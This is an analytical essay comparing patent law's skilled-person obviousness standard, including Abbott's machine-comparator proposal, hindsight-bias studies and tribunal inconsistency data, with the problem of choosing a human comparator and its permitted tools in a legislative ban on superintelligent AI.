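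CIPA, the British patent attorneys' institute, thought the patent system was generally coping with AI and advised that reforms should deal only with existing difficulties. That advice suits patent law, because a tribunal can take evidence about AI tools in each case and an error usually affects only one patent.

### Deciding about tools in a superintelligence ban

Congress could leave the same gap in a ban by referring to "human cognitive performance" without mentioning tools. A developer could then argue for any of the tests that the commenters proposed. Suppose its system scores 78 out of 100 on a set of legal tasks, while lawyers score 60 without AI, 70 with the tools that most of them use, and 80 with the best tool that anyone can buy. The system exceeds the first two human scores but not the third, so the developer will favour a test like AUTM's, which is based on the tools a person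 could find and access.

In patent cases, the same test would help the challengers. Whether the test is strict or lenient therefore depends on whether the law penalises falling within human ability or exceeding it. Legislators who borrowed the test from patent law without noticing this would weaken their own ban.

A definition of superintelligence could specify which tools the human in the comparison may use. It could allow any tool that at least half of the practitioners in a domain used during the previous year, according to an official survey, except the system under test and close copies of it. Or it could require that people be tested without AI, which is less realistic but simpler to administer.

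If legislators leave the choice to officials and courts, they could take a long time to make it. The patent office first asked how AI affects the skilled person in August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. In July 2025, almost six years later, Baker Botts was still telling its clients that future guidance "may address this issue".

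## What happens when the comparator is a machine

The commenters of 2024 mostly kept a human as the comparator and argued about which tools she should be assumed to have. Five years earlier, the law professor Ryan Abbott had argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that the human would eventually have to be replaced. On his account, AI first helps the skilled person, then takes her place, and finally makes every invention obvious. A superintelligence ban would be unlikely to adopt a machine comparator on purpose, because it would then compare one AI system with another. But a ban that lets the people in its comparison use AI tools can end up making nearly the same comparison.

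### Abbott's argument, step by step

Abbott argues that if the average worker in a field becomes more capable, the standard has to rise too, or the patent office will grant monopolies on routine work. He divides the change into five phases. In the table, narrow AI means a system built for one kind of problem.

| Phase | Who makes inventions | Who the skilled person is | Abbott's timing in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
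| 1 | People | A person | Past, ending in 1998 or earlier |
| 2 | Mostly people, some narrow AI | A person using technology | Present |
| 3 | People and narrow AI in competition | A person using technology, or narrow AI, depending on the field | Near future |
| 4 | Narrow and general AI, both ahead of people | General AI, which may use narrow AI | Perhaps 25 years away |
| 5 | Superintelligent AI | Superintelligent AI | Long term |

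For the second phase, Abbott would only add a sixth factor, "technologies used by active workers", to the usual five for determining the level of skill. This is close to the rule that the skilled person has whatever tools are ordinary in her field.

The largest change comes in the third phase, when the standard way to work on a problem is to give it to an inventive machine. Abbott calls a machine inventive if its contribution would make it an inventor if it were human, and in this phase he would treat the machine as the skilled person. Judge Rich's skilled person followed conventional wisdom and did not innovate. But when every laboratory has an inventive machine, its output is the conventional work of the field, and Abbott thinks that output should no longer earn patents.

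He admits that using a person equipped with the machine as the comparator would give the same result and might be simpler to administer. He prefers the machine alone because it emphasises where the inventive work happens, but that is a weak reason to remove the person when the statute says "person".

Abbott illustrates the phases with *Mobil Oil v. Amoco Chemicals*, a dispute about catalysts for refining petroleum. The court's skilled person had at least a master's degree in chemistry or chemical engineering and two or three years' experience. Abbott imagines the same dispute at three dates. In 2019, the chemist might test her designs with an AI system such as IBM's Watson, which would have a database of catalysts from every field. A catalyst closely related to one used for making ammonia might then be obvious. Ten years later, chemists specify the properties they want and a machine designs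 the catalyst, so the machine becomes the standard. Fifteen years after that, the court asks a general AI whether the catalyst is obvious.

Abbott would make applicants disclose when a machine did an inventor's work, and the patent office would count the disclosures to find out which phase a field has reached. Applicants would have a reason not to disclose, because each disclosure helps raise the standard in their own field. Romm (2021), in *Putting the Person in PHOSITA*, objects that the disclosures could also lead examiners to set the level too high for inventions made with AI.

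The step to superintelligence is the weakest part of Abbott's argument. He sees no limit to how intelligent computers can become, so he concludes that commonly used machines may one day find every invention obvious. His book *The Reasonable Robot* is more definite: "To a superintelligent AI, everything will be obvious." But obviousness depends on the machines in ordinary use, and a better machine can still produce inventions that are not obvious to them. Some inventions also depend on facts that nobody has collected yet. Abbott allows for both possibilities, though he expects advanced machines to need less private data.

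Written Description (2017), a patent-law blog, doubted that everything would become obvious, because machines were not better than people at everything. That point described the machines of 2017 and has held up less well than the other two points. Abbott's timetable may have been too slow. He put general AI perhaps 25 years away, but seven years later OpenAI's president claimed that Astra might qualify.

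Abbott does not think the end of patents would be much of a loss. If ordinary researchers routinely invent things, the public gets the inventions without granting monopolies. He makes a partial exception for drugs, because the industry puts the cost of a new approval at about $2.2 billion, mostly for clinical trials. The same blog's *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018) turns this exception into an objection. Many promising drug candidates are already obvious to chemists, and companies want patents to recover the cost of the trials. A machine comparator would measure how hard the compound was to think of, but the difficulty in those cases is paying for the trials.

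### What the machine can reproduce

Judges already struggle to imagine what another person would have found obvious, and Abbott expects them to struggle more with a machine. He therefore suggests asking instead whether the standard machine could have reproduced the invention independently and with sufficient ease. A tribunal might give Watson the prior art and all public data, and allow it a day to produce a new catalyst. The time limit is necessary because a program with partly random output would eventually produce almost anything.

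Someone also has to choose which machine sets the standard. Suppose DeepMind's system has 35 per cent of the market for catalyst research and Watson has 20 per cent. If DeepMind's system alone sets the standard, its own inventions are more likely to look obvious than Watson's. Abbott would use both and refuse a patent only if both could reproduce the invention, so that a machine that outperforms its competitors can still earn patents. But then the weakest machine sets the standard, so he would exclude machines below some market share. He concedes that the cut-off would be arbitrary.

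Written Description objects that the result would often depend on how someone describes the problem to the machine. The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose a model produces the patented catalyst once in 1,000 runs when prompted for "a better catalyst", and once in 20 when the prompt specifies the family of compounds to try. The table gives the chance that at least one run succeeds.

| Prompt | 1 run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
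|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Specific | 5% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

A weaker model that succeeded once in 100,000 runs with the general prompt would have about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 runs. The patent's owner will therefore ask for a weak model, a general prompt and a single run, and the challenger will ask for the opposite.

Abbott answers that the limits should follow how researchers in the field actually use the machines, and that the new test only has to be slightly better than the old one. This is a fair answer about the number of runs, since the tribunal can run a model 100 times if chemists normally do. It is less convincing about the prompt. As the blog points out, the hard part of many inventions is finding the right problem, so a tribunal that puts a well-chosen problem in the prompt may already have done the inventor's work.

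A reproduction test should also count a success only if an ordinary worker would have recognised it. The tribunal can pick the successful run out of 1,000 by comparing them with the patent, but a chemist without the patent may not know which of the 1,000 suggestions works. Abbott's response to the *Request for Comments on Patenting Artificial Intelligence Inventions* (2019) accepts that choosing one solution from numerous outputs can make the chooser an inventor.

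Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, thinks that tribunals no longer have to imagine what a machine would find obvious, because they can ask a chatbot. He tested this with his own patents, asking ChatGPT and Claude why anyone would combine his radio transceiver with his drone for exercising dogs. Both answered that there was no real motivation, although his question suggested there was one. When he replaced the radio with another of his animal management patents, Claude answered that the combination would probably be obvious.

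Perritt reports, however, that in a longer analysis Claude reached the wrong conclusion because it relied on a document that was not prior art, having been filed after the application. A few conversations cannot show how often such mistakes happen. More importantly, a model with the finished invention in its prompt is like a judge with the patent in front of her, so asking for its opinion brings back the hindsight that Abbott's reproduction test is at least meant to exclude.

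A related proposal is to use a language model's probabilities instead of its opinion. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. A tribunal could give it the prior art and the problem, then calculate the probability it assigns to the claim's wording. If that probability were high, the claim would look like a predictable next step. The tribunal would not have to decide how many times to run the model.

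The raw probability that a language model assigns to a patent claim is a poor measure of inventiveness by itself. If each word of a 100-word claim has a probability of one half, the whole claim has a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, however obvious the invention. The tribunal would have to compare the claim with other solutions of similar length, and a lawyer could change the probability by rewording the claim. Nonsense is also improbable, so a low probability does not show that a claim is inventive. The measure might be useful as one piece of evidence, but it depends on the model, the prompt and the training data.

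### Alternatives that keep a person in the comparison

Perritt agrees with Abbott that AI raises the level of skill, and says that practically everyone in any technical field now uses it in some way. But he disagrees that this makes everything obvious. He thinks AI is good at inventing the way Thomas Edison did, by trying thousands of options, but cannot have a sudden insight like the one that gave Nikola Tesla the idea for his motor. He argues that language models learn from what people have already written, and that nobody has written about a true insight before it occurs.

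However, a combination can be new even if all its parts are in the training data. Perritt himself cites the psychologist D. K. Simonton, who modelled scientific creativity as a largely random process of combination, which a machine can do. One of Perritt's examples of insight is William Shockley's junction transistor, but he also says that Shockley predicted its behaviour mathematically before building it, which sounds like systematic work.

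His proposal is also hard to reconcile with section 103's rule on the manner of invention. If examiners looked for flashes of insight, two people could apply to patent the same transistor, and the one who had worked methodically would be less likely to succeed.

Haque and colleagues would keep the person skilled in the art but recalibrate her "ordinary creativity". They describe a team that solves a protein-folding problem with an AI tool that anybody with basic knowledge of the field could use. They would ask whether people with ordinary creativity and such tools could have produced the solution, rather than how much of it came from the machine. In 2024 they expected that by 2026 asking a chatbot for a customised solution might be as routine as multiplying on a calculator.

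In *Taking Artificial Intelligence Beyond the Turing Test*, Reinbold suggests a more specialised comparator, "a person having ordinary skill in AI". The tribunal would look at the user's starting point, her reasons for trying the approach, her expectation of success and her control over the process, including her choice of data. This test accounts for the possibility that two chemists with the same model get very different results. It also moves attention from the invention to the inventor's effort. Reinbold does not extend it to inventions that AI makes independently, which worry Abbott most.

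Kahwaji (2025), in *Safeguarding a Human-centric Patent System*, defends the human comparator on different grounds. Kahwaji calls replacing the skilled person with a machine "posthumanist" and considers it neither proportionate nor appropriate. Kahwaji argues that a patent is a bargain between society and inventors, so human effort and needs should remain at its centre. Because this is a claim about whom the law should serve, better machines would not refute it. It also doesn't imply a low standard, as Kahwaji thinks the public might be better off if only significant inventions received patents.

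Romm takes the simplest position, that AI is a tool like any other and the existing test can cope with it at least until AI has human-like intelligence. That seems right for patents. A court that asks what a chemist with an ordinary machine would have found obvious will usually reach Abbott's result without Abbott's new category, as the blog Written Description argued in 2017. The blog also applied Burk and Lemley's point about disclosure to predict that a machine comparator could lead to fewer patents, which would be broader and explain less.

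### How each release raises the human level

None of these writers was concerned with banning AI, but they all assume that tools raise the level of the skilled person. Simple algebra shows how that assumption affects a ban.

Suppose the law bans any AI system that outscores the human comparator by more than 10 points on a set of professional tasks, and that scores have no upper limit. The comparator is a practitioner who would score 50 without AI but may use any AI tool in ordinary use. When practitioners work with a new system, they score 3 points less than it would alone, because they sometimes overrule it when it is right. Each developer waits until the previous system is in ordinary use before releasing the next.

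| System | S | H at the time | S − H | If H moves | If H stays at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 50 | 8 | Legal | Legal |
| B | 64 | 55 | 9 | Legal | Banned |
| C | 70 | 61 | 9 | Legal | Banned |
| D | 76 | 67 | 9 | Legal | Banned |

The law would have banned a system that scored 61 if it had come first, but System D is legal with a score of 76 because A, B and C have raised the human level.

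If people working with a system score c points lower than the system does alone, the next system may score up to m − c points more than the last one. In the example, that is 10 − 3 = 7 points. The ban therefore limits the gain per release but not the total gain. If a developer adds 6 points per release, the tenth system can legally score 112, more than twice what an unaided practitioner scores.

The result depends on the size of the margin, m, which is above zero under the Statement's "significantly" but zero under the sponsors' wording of 23 September. If people still lose 3 points by working with a system, the limit stays at 50, because no legal system raises the human level. If people and AI together do, say, 4 points better than AI alone, the limit rises by 4 points with each release, even without a margin.

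The phrase "most domains" leaves another loophole. Suppose the law lists twenty domains. One system scores 90 in the first ten and zero in the rest, and a second system does the reverse. Both are legal, because ten out of twenty is not most. Once both are in ordinary use, practitioners score 87 in every domain with their help. A general system that scores 85 in all twenty is then legal too, although unaided practitioners still score 50.

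### When the human may use the system under test

The problem is worse if the practitioner may use the very system that the regulator is testing. She can copy its answers, so her performance (H) is at least as good as the system's (S). S − H is therefore never above zero, and no system crosses the threshold.

This argument assumes that people would pass the answers on, but in experiments they often don't. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did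 worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than the people, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. Both studies used systems now far out of date, so the gap may since have grown or shrunk.

With the doctors' figures, S is about 90 and H is 76. If m is 10, the system exceeds the threshold by 4 points, even though every doctor could have copied its answers. So the circularity depends on whether H is the score people could get or the score they do get. Patent law's skilled person is hypothetical, and a court might well assume that a sensible doctor defers to a tool she knows to be more reliable. H would then be about 90, and the ban would prohibit nothing.

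Measuring what real people do avoids this, but it gives the developer an incentive to persuade doctors to accept the system's answers without checking them, because H then rises towards 90 and the system becomes legal. The sponsors of a ban presumably do not want to create that incentive.

Counting only tools in ordinary use removes the circularity until the system is released. Suppose practitioners score 61 and a new system scores 75. The excess is 14 points, so the law bans the system. But suppose it is released anyway, perhaps by a developer abroad, and practitioners start using it. They now score 72, so the excess is only 3 points. If the regulator tests the system again, it passes. Fixing one date of comparison for each system would prevent this.

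That would not help with the next system. A developer who starts later faces a human level of 72 and may legally build a system that scores 82. The rule on ordinary tools does not stop this upward drift, and all the practitioners in the table of four releases were already following it. To stop the drift, legislators would have to test people without AI, or with a fixed list of tools that excludes later releases. Even then, people would learn methods that AI systems had discovered, and the human level would still rise, though probably more slowly.

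### Why the same rise helps in one law and hurts in the other

In patent law, a more capable skilled person means fewer patents. Anybody may use what the patent office refuses to protect, so Abbott can welcome a rising standard. He even calls it desirable that companies might enter an arms race to build "ever more intelligent computers capable of outdoing the standard".

A rising human level reduces what a ban prohibits, which weakens a law meant to prevent the arms race. Each developer that releases a system also expands what its competitors may legally build, including competitors that have done nothing to make their own systems safe. The counterpart to Abbott's fifth phase comes when people have superintelligent tools and the law counts those tools as ordinary. No system then exceeds the human comparator by much, so the ban remains in force but prohibits nothing.

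Delay also has opposite effects in patent law and AI regulation. Examiners who are slow to recognise that chemists use AI will grant patents that the public would be better off without, while equally slow regulators will go on banning systems that no longer exceed what people can do with their tools. The regulators' mistake harms developers, but the sponsors of a ban would probably find it easier to accept.

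## How consistently the standard is applied, and how it is proved

Judge Learned Hand called the old requirement of "invention" a phantom in *Harries et al. v. Air King Products Co., Inc* (Hand, 1950), a dispute over electron tubes, but he avoided deciding whether the patents met it. The patents covered tubes with a long stream of electrons, and the defendant's streams were much shorter, so its tubes did not infringe. The court could assume that the patents were valid and still rule for the defendant.

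Hand thought this was usually the safer course. To decide whether there was an invention, a judge had to reconstruct the field as it had been beforehand, then compare the discovery with what could be expected of "a hypostatized average practitioner", an abstraction treated as a real person. He warned against judging the discovery by how much the inventor had physically changed, because even a small change can require seeing the problem in a new way. He also admitted that the physics was beyond the judges, who had to rely on experts, and that these experts were advocates with "the inevitable bias that advocacy engenders".

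Congress replaced "invention" with obviousness two years later. Mandel, in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, argues that the problem remained, because neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious". The Supreme Court has compared the test with negligence, but negligence has a substantive definition, and Hand had given a formula for it in 1947. A person is negligent if avoiding the accident would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the harm. If a $100 guard rail would prevent a one-in-fifty chance of a $10,000 injury, leaving it out is negligent, because 0.02 × $10,000 is $200. Jurors seldom have such numbers, but in a negligence case they at least know what to compare, whereas obviousness has no equivalent formula.

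Holbrook and Janis (2024) also warn against taking the comparison between the skilled person and the reasonable person too far. The reasonable person in negligence law is meant to stop judges from applying their own views about acceptable behaviour. A judge probably has such views about driving but is unlikely to have any about electron streams, so she has to get the skilled person's views from somebody else.

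### What knowing the answer does

*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel 2006) reported the first experiments on hindsight in patent decisions. Mandel gave mock jurors a description of a field, its prior art and the problem an inventor was working on, adapted from patents that had been challenged in court. One group judged obviousness from that description alone, while another also read one sentence revealing the invention. Mandel repeated the baseball scenario for *Patently Non-Obvious II*, and the table combines both sets of baseball results.

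| Invention | "Obvious", without seeing the invention | "Obvious", after seeing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball training product | 34% | 71% | 37 points |
| Fishing lure | 23% | 54% | 31 points |

Mandel considers this effect larger than in other legal judgments, where researchers had found shifts of 24 to 34 points, though on the combined figures only the baseball result is above that range. The effect is large either way. Warning jurors about hindsight did not significantly reduce it, nor did the *Graham* framework or the Federal Circuit's suggestion test. That weakens one of the main arguments for a rigid test, that it protects inventors from hindsight.

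The experiments show that knowing the invention changes jurors' answers, but they don't show which answer is correct. A juror who can't think of a better fishing lure may call any solution non-obvious, even if a lure designer might have found it in an afternoon. Mandel also chose simple products so that jurors would need little information about the skilled person. The results therefore don't show how well jurors can apply a particular level of skill.

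Other psychological research suggests that they would find it hard. In one experiment that Mandel describes, people tapped out the rhythm of a well-known tune and predicted that listeners would recognise it half the time, but listeners recognised it only 3 per cent of the time. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and could not imagine hearing the taps without it.

Tan (2022) looked for hindsight in real patent applications, including cases where an examiner withdrew an obviousness refusal after reading the applicant's objections. Tan theorizes that examiners are more likely to overestimate obviousness when inventors move into less familiar areas of technology. A withdrawn refusal is better evidence than a mock juror's opinion because the examiner has reconsidered a real case. It is still an imperfect measure of error, since a persistent applicant with a good lawyer may also get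 a correct refusal withdrawn.

### How often tribunals disagree

Mandel also compared how different American tribunals decided obviousness. He worked backwards from 31 December 2015 until he had 100 decisions of each kind or reached March 2013. The board in the table is the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which is part of the patent office. It hears appeals from applicants whom an examiner has refused and conducts inter partes reviews, in which a third party challenges a granted patent.

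| Tribunal | Type of case | Decisions | Found non-obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Appeal from an examiner's refusal | 100 | 37% |
| Federal Circuit | Appeal from the board's refusal | 41 | 10% |
| Board | Inter partes review | 100 | 21% |
| District courts | Infringement suit | 100 | 58% |
| Federal Circuit | Infringement suit | 56 | 54% |

Mandel's strongest evidence of inconsistency is the first row. The board had the same evidence as the examiner but disagreed in 37 per cent of the appeals, which he thinks is not far from the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

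That comparison is probably too harsh. With 100 decisions, the margin of error is about nine points either way. More importantly, Mandel counted a disagreement whenever the board found at least some of the claims non-obvious. If the board disagreed with examiners on a random 9 per cent of claims, an application with five claims would have a 38 per cent chance (1 − 0.91⁵) of at least one disagreement. Claims in the same application tend to be allowed or rejected together, so the real rate per claim is probably higher than 9 per cent, but it could be well below 37 per cent.

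Applicants also choose which refusals to appeal. Suppose examiners refuse 1,000 applications, applicants appeal 100 of them, and the board disagrees with the examiner in 37. The board is then known to disagree with 3.7 per cent of all refusals, but nobody has checked the other 900. Mandel doubts that this selection explains much, because an appeal is cheap compared with the average cost of obtaining a patent, roughly $22,000. But an applicant who thinks the examiner's objection is reasonable can narrow her claims instead of appealing, so selection matters more than he allows.

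The board and the examiners are technically trained, and most federal judges are not. If training mattered a great deal, the board should agree more with examiners than with judges. But the Federal Circuit disagreed with the board in only 10 per cent of the refusals it reviewed. Mandel finds no sign that expertise makes decisions more accurate. He acknowledges, however, that applicants who reach the Federal Circuit have already lost twice and may simply have weaker cases.

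The board found the patents obvious in 79 per cent of those inter partes review decisions, against 42 per cent in the district courts. Randall Rader, who had written the *Kubin* opinion, called the board a "death squad" for patents. Some of the gap may come from the different burdens of proof. The two forums also hear different cases with different evidence, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how inconsistently the standard is applied.

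Mandel also collected earlier counts of how often patents survived obviousness challenges in infringement cases, including counts by Allison and Lemley, Cotropia, and Rantanen.

| Researchers | Courts | Period | Patents found non-obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison and Lemley | District courts and Federal Circuit | 1989–1996 | 64% |
| Cotropia | Federal Circuit | 2002–2005 | 56% |
| Rantanen | Federal Circuit | 1997–2007 | 57% |
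| Rantanen | Federal Circuit | 2007–2012 | 43% |
| Mandel | Federal Circuit | 2013–2015 | 54% |

The drop after 2007 fits *KSR*, which made the skilled person more creative. Mandel thinks the Federal Circuit has since been gradually returning to its earlier approach. His sample has only 56 decisions, giving a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the rate may not have changed since Rantanen's second period.

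Using court outcomes to measure the standard has a more basic problem. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that parties settle clear cases and go to trial over uncertain ones. If both sides have the same amount at stake, each should win about half the trials, however strict the law is. Patent owners usually have more to lose than the companies they sue, because losing a patent also means losing the licence fees that others pay for it, so their win rate need not be exactly half. But a rate close to 50 per cent is weak evidence about whether judges apply the test consistently.

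Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman avoided some of these selection effects by following individual patent examiners through promotions that reduced the time allowed for each application. After these promotions, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Since the statute and the examiner stayed the same, the outcome depended partly on how much time the examiner had.

Most of this research measures the whole decision and does not isolate the effect of the skilled-person standard. A court that upholds a patent may have set a low level of skill, read the prior art narrowly, or believed the owner's expert. A busy examiner may have missed a document without changing her view of what an ordinary engineer can do. To isolate the standard's effect, a researcher would have to give judges the same invention and prior art and vary only the level of skill, which is more or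 less what happened by accident in *Daiichi*. In *Graham*, according to Mandel, the Supreme Court itself decided what a skilled person would have found obvious without any record of what such a person knew.

### Who may speak for the skilled person

The skilled person is hypothetical and cannot testify, so each side hires an expert, and the two experts usually disagree. Each expert describes the training that people in the field had on the relevant date, explains how those people would have understood the earlier documents, and gives an opinion on what they would have done next.

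Mandel doubts that a judge or juror without technical training can choose between two plausible experts. One might testify that combining a particular drug and coating was routine, and the other that no chemist would have tried it. The judge then has to decide a question of chemistry on which two chemists disagree. Cross-examination may expose a careless witness, but it can't give the judge the knowledge to settle an honest disagreement.

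Courts can at least control who testifies. In *Kyocera v. ITC* (2022), a dispute about power nailers, the skilled person had at least two years' experience designing such tools. One side's expert had advanced engineering degrees and knew other fastening tools well, but he had not designed power nailers. The Federal Circuit held that a witness must have at least ordinary skill in the field to testify from the skilled person's viewpoint, so the expert could not give an opinion on infringement. The rule also applies to testimony on obviousness.

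In *Osseo v. Planmeca* (2024), the same court declined to extend the rule. The expert had gained the necessary experience only after the date of the dental imaging invention. The court let his testimony stand, because someone who acquires the skill later can still learn what people knew earlier. That seems sensible, since a patent can be in court twenty years after its filing date, and a stricter rule would leave only older witnesses, who might not remember the period accurately.

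*Kyocera* makes disputes about the level of skill more important, because a party that persuades the court to require a doctorate may also get its opponent's witness disqualified. But the rule sets only a minimum. A professor with forty years' experience easily meets it, although she may have as much trouble imagining an ordinary engineer's view as the tappers had imagining a listener's.

Judges are also supposed to check whether an expert's reasoning is reliable. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), a case about damages, the Federal Circuit considered this question in a rare sitting of all its active judges. According to Fish & Richardson's *5 in '25*, they faulted a trial judge for admitting an expert's testimony without any analysis. An opinion about an imaginary person is harder to check than one about damages, because there is no sale price or licence to compare it with.

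Lord Justice Arnold, an English appeal judge, has suggested changing the order in which experts see the evidence. Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* describes his proposal, known as sequential unmasking. The lawyers would first ask the expert what people in the field generally knew. They would then show her the prior art and ask which steps would have been obvious ways to solve a particular problem. She would see the patent only after she had answered.

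This would put the expert in roughly the position of Mandel's jurors who had not seen the invention. It seems a better remedy than warning her about hindsight, since a warning did not work on his jurors. Some hindsight would remain, because a lawyer who has read the patent still chooses the documents and words the problem. It may also be hard to find an expert who has never heard of a famous invention.

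### Who has to prove it, and who decides again

An American patent examiner only has to show that an invention is more likely than not obvious, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. A challenger in inter partes review has the same burden. In court, the law presumes that a granted patent is valid, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011) that a challenger must prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence. This standard is higher, but courts attach no exact percentage to it.

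Suppose a decision-maker is 60 per cent sure that a patented hinge would have been obvious. The patent fails in inter partes review but probably survives in court. Both tribunals may have the same skilled person in mind and read the same documents in the same way. The outcomes differ only because the tribunals divide the risk of error differently between the patent owner and the challenger.

The burden of proof may have a smaller effect in practice. Mandel cites an experiment in which mock jurors reached similar verdicts under different standards of proof, and doubts that the burden explains much of the 37-point gap between the board and the district courts. Jurors may not distinguish well between being fairly sure and very sure. The board's judges, who apply the lower burden every week, might distinguish more carefully.

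On appeal, the Federal Circuit is supposed to respect what the jury, judge or board found on questions of fact, which include the level of skill, the motivation to combine documents and the expectation of success. The final question, whether the invention was obvious, is one of law, and the court decides it afresh.

Crouch argues in *The Law/Fact Lever* that this lets the Federal Circuit avoid deferring. If the court disagrees with how a jury assessed the evidence, it can describe the mistake as an error about the legal standard and substitute its own answer. His example is *Medivis v. Novarad* (2026), a case about a headset that adds images to a surgeon's view of a patient.

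The Supreme Court came close to addressing this problem in 1986. In *Dennison v. Panduit*, it sent the case back to the Federal Circuit because it doubted that the judges had deferred enough to the trial court's findings. The Federal Circuit replied that its conclusion was one of law, not fact, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. The distinction between law and fact therefore gives appeal judges considerable freedom, but it also lets one court correct trial judges who apply the test differently.

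### Checking the hypothetical against real events

Tribunals can consider objective evidence as well as experts' opinions. This evidence includes the kinds mentioned in *Graham*, along with unexpected results, praise from the industry and copying by competitors. If several good laboratories tried to make a stable version of a drug and failed, it is harder to believe that an ordinary chemist would have found the solution obvious.

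Courts also require a link, called a nexus, between the evidence and the invention. A phone may sell well because of its camera or its advertising, neither of which shows that its patented hinge was inventive. In a case involving the company Ancora, the Federal Circuit made an exception for licences to the patent itself. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court reasoned that such licences are directly tied to the patented technology, whereas a product may have many other features. That is reasonable, though a company may also take a licence because it is cheaper than a lawsuit.

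The clearest recent example of objective evidence deciding a case is *Google v. DDC Technology* (Federal Circuit, 5 November 2026). The patents covered a virtual reality viewer that holds a smartphone inside it, with a mechanism on the outside for pressing the screen, which the user can't reach. Google relied on two older documents. According to National Law Review's *A “Genius” Button and a Costly Silence*, one described a viewer with a remote touch circuit and the other a device for pressing a touchscreen inside a waterproof case.

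Google won nearly every argument about the skilled person on two of the main claims. According to WilmerHale's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* (2026), the patent office's board found that the documents together disclosed every element, and that a skilled person would have had a reason to combine them and would have expected to succeed. The board still refused to hold the claims obvious, because it also found strong evidence that Google had copied the invention and moderate evidence of industry praise.

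The praise came from Google's own engineers, who had replied to videos of the inventor's prototype. One wrote "that button is genius", according to the National Law Review article. Google argued that the engineers were being polite to a possible business partner. The board had taken this into account and disregarded a third reply, which said only that the button looked neat. To assess copying, the board compared Google's later viewer with the inventor's prototype and a commercial viewer, rather than just checking whether Google's viewer matched the patent claims.

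The Federal Circuit affirmed. It said that objective evidence can overcome a strong case based on the prior art, though not if that evidence is far weaker than the case. The board had not called Google's case strong, and it had rejected two of Google's reasons for combining the documents before accepting a third. Google also did not challenge the weight the board had given each finding. The *National Law Review* article points out that calling the evidence of copying "strong" does not show how much it should count against a well-supported combination.

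The emails seem to be better evidence than the copying. Mandel's experiments suggest that people find an invention more obvious once they have seen it, so an engineer who sees a button and still calls it genius does so despite this bias. Copying is more ambiguous. A company may copy a good design because nobody there could have thought of it, or because copying saves a week's work.

*Google v. DDC* does not show that a little praise will usually save a patent. In *Yita v. MacNeil* (2023), the board also found a reason to combine the earlier documents, but it called the patent owner's objective evidence "compelling". The Federal Circuit reversed because the board had made a legal error in assessing that evidence. In May 2025 the court upheld three decisions against BillJCo, which was in a dispute with Apple. Crouch (2025), in *Federal Circuit on Negative Limitations and Secondary Considerations*,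 criticised the court's approach to objective evidence as rigid.

Juries also need to hear about this evidence. In *Inline Plastics v. Lacerta* (2024), a case about tamper-resistant food containers, the Federal Circuit set aside a jury's finding of invalidity because the judge's instructions on objective evidence were faulty, as Harness IP's *Failure to Give Jury Instruction on Objective Indicia After Evidence Was Presented* explains. According to Knobbe Martens' *2024 Federal Circuit Year in Review* (2025), the lesson is that judges must describe every relevant kind of objective evidence to the jury. However, Mandel found in 2006 that such evidence did not cure hindsight bias in his mock jurors.

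A patent lawyer writing in the National Law Review argues that better AI tools will not erase objective evidence, because making a solution easier to generate does not change the fact that others tried and failed. This is only partly convincing. If chemists failed in 2019 without an AI model that was ordinary by the 2026 filing date, their failure is weak evidence of how hard the problem was for a chemist who had the model. Failures by people with the same tools are much better evidence. The article gives a good example, in which a team tries many ways of making a language model produce valid configuration files and keeps a dated log of those that don't work.

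### The case for keeping the standard

Despite these problems, the standard has lasted since *Hotchkiss*. Survival alone proves little, since courts also kept the vague requirement of "invention" for decades. But tribunals have had many chances to abandon the skilled person, and under the proposed replacements someone would still have to decide how large a step deserves a patent.

Many disputes about the level of skill also don't affect the outcome. The parties in *KSR* did not seriously contest it, and in *Okajima* a lower level could only have helped the side that was already winning. An engineer deciding whether to apply for a patent on a slightly longer screw doesn't need to know the exact level of skill in her field. Published decisions over-represent difficult cases, because parties with a clear answer tend to settle.

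Precedent narrows the range further. Courts have ruled on many fields, and a lawyer can usually predict that the skilled person will have a relevant degree and a few years' experience, and that the tribunal will want a reason to combine earlier designs. But she often can't predict how the judge will decide a close case once all of that is settled. Mandel thinks precedent helps much less here than in negligence cases, where safety regulations and industry customs offer some guidance.

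Mandel's data also show more agreement than his conclusion suggests. The board agreed entirely with the examiner in 63 per cent of the appeals, and the Federal Circuit agreed with the board in about 90 per cent of the refusals that reached it. Those rates would be unlikely if the examiners, the board and the court were all guessing.

A newer way to look for regularity is to measure how well written criteria predict decisions. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict human judgments in seven domains, including whether American examiners granted patents. They compared models that used written criteria with models that could also learn directly from the texts and outcomes. In law, a category that includes patents, they estimate that people can put at least 85 per cent of the measured preference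 into words. This suggests that examiners do not rely mainly on a private sense of what deserves a patent. But a model can predict an examiner's habits even if those habits are wrong, and the study did not separately test judgments about obviousness or the skilled person.

The standard seems usable but imprecise. It works fairly well when an invention is clearly obvious or clearly not, and tribunals can correct a mistake about the level of skill on appeal. In close cases, the result may depend on the forum, the burden of proof and the witnesses.

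### Rules of proof for a superintelligence ban

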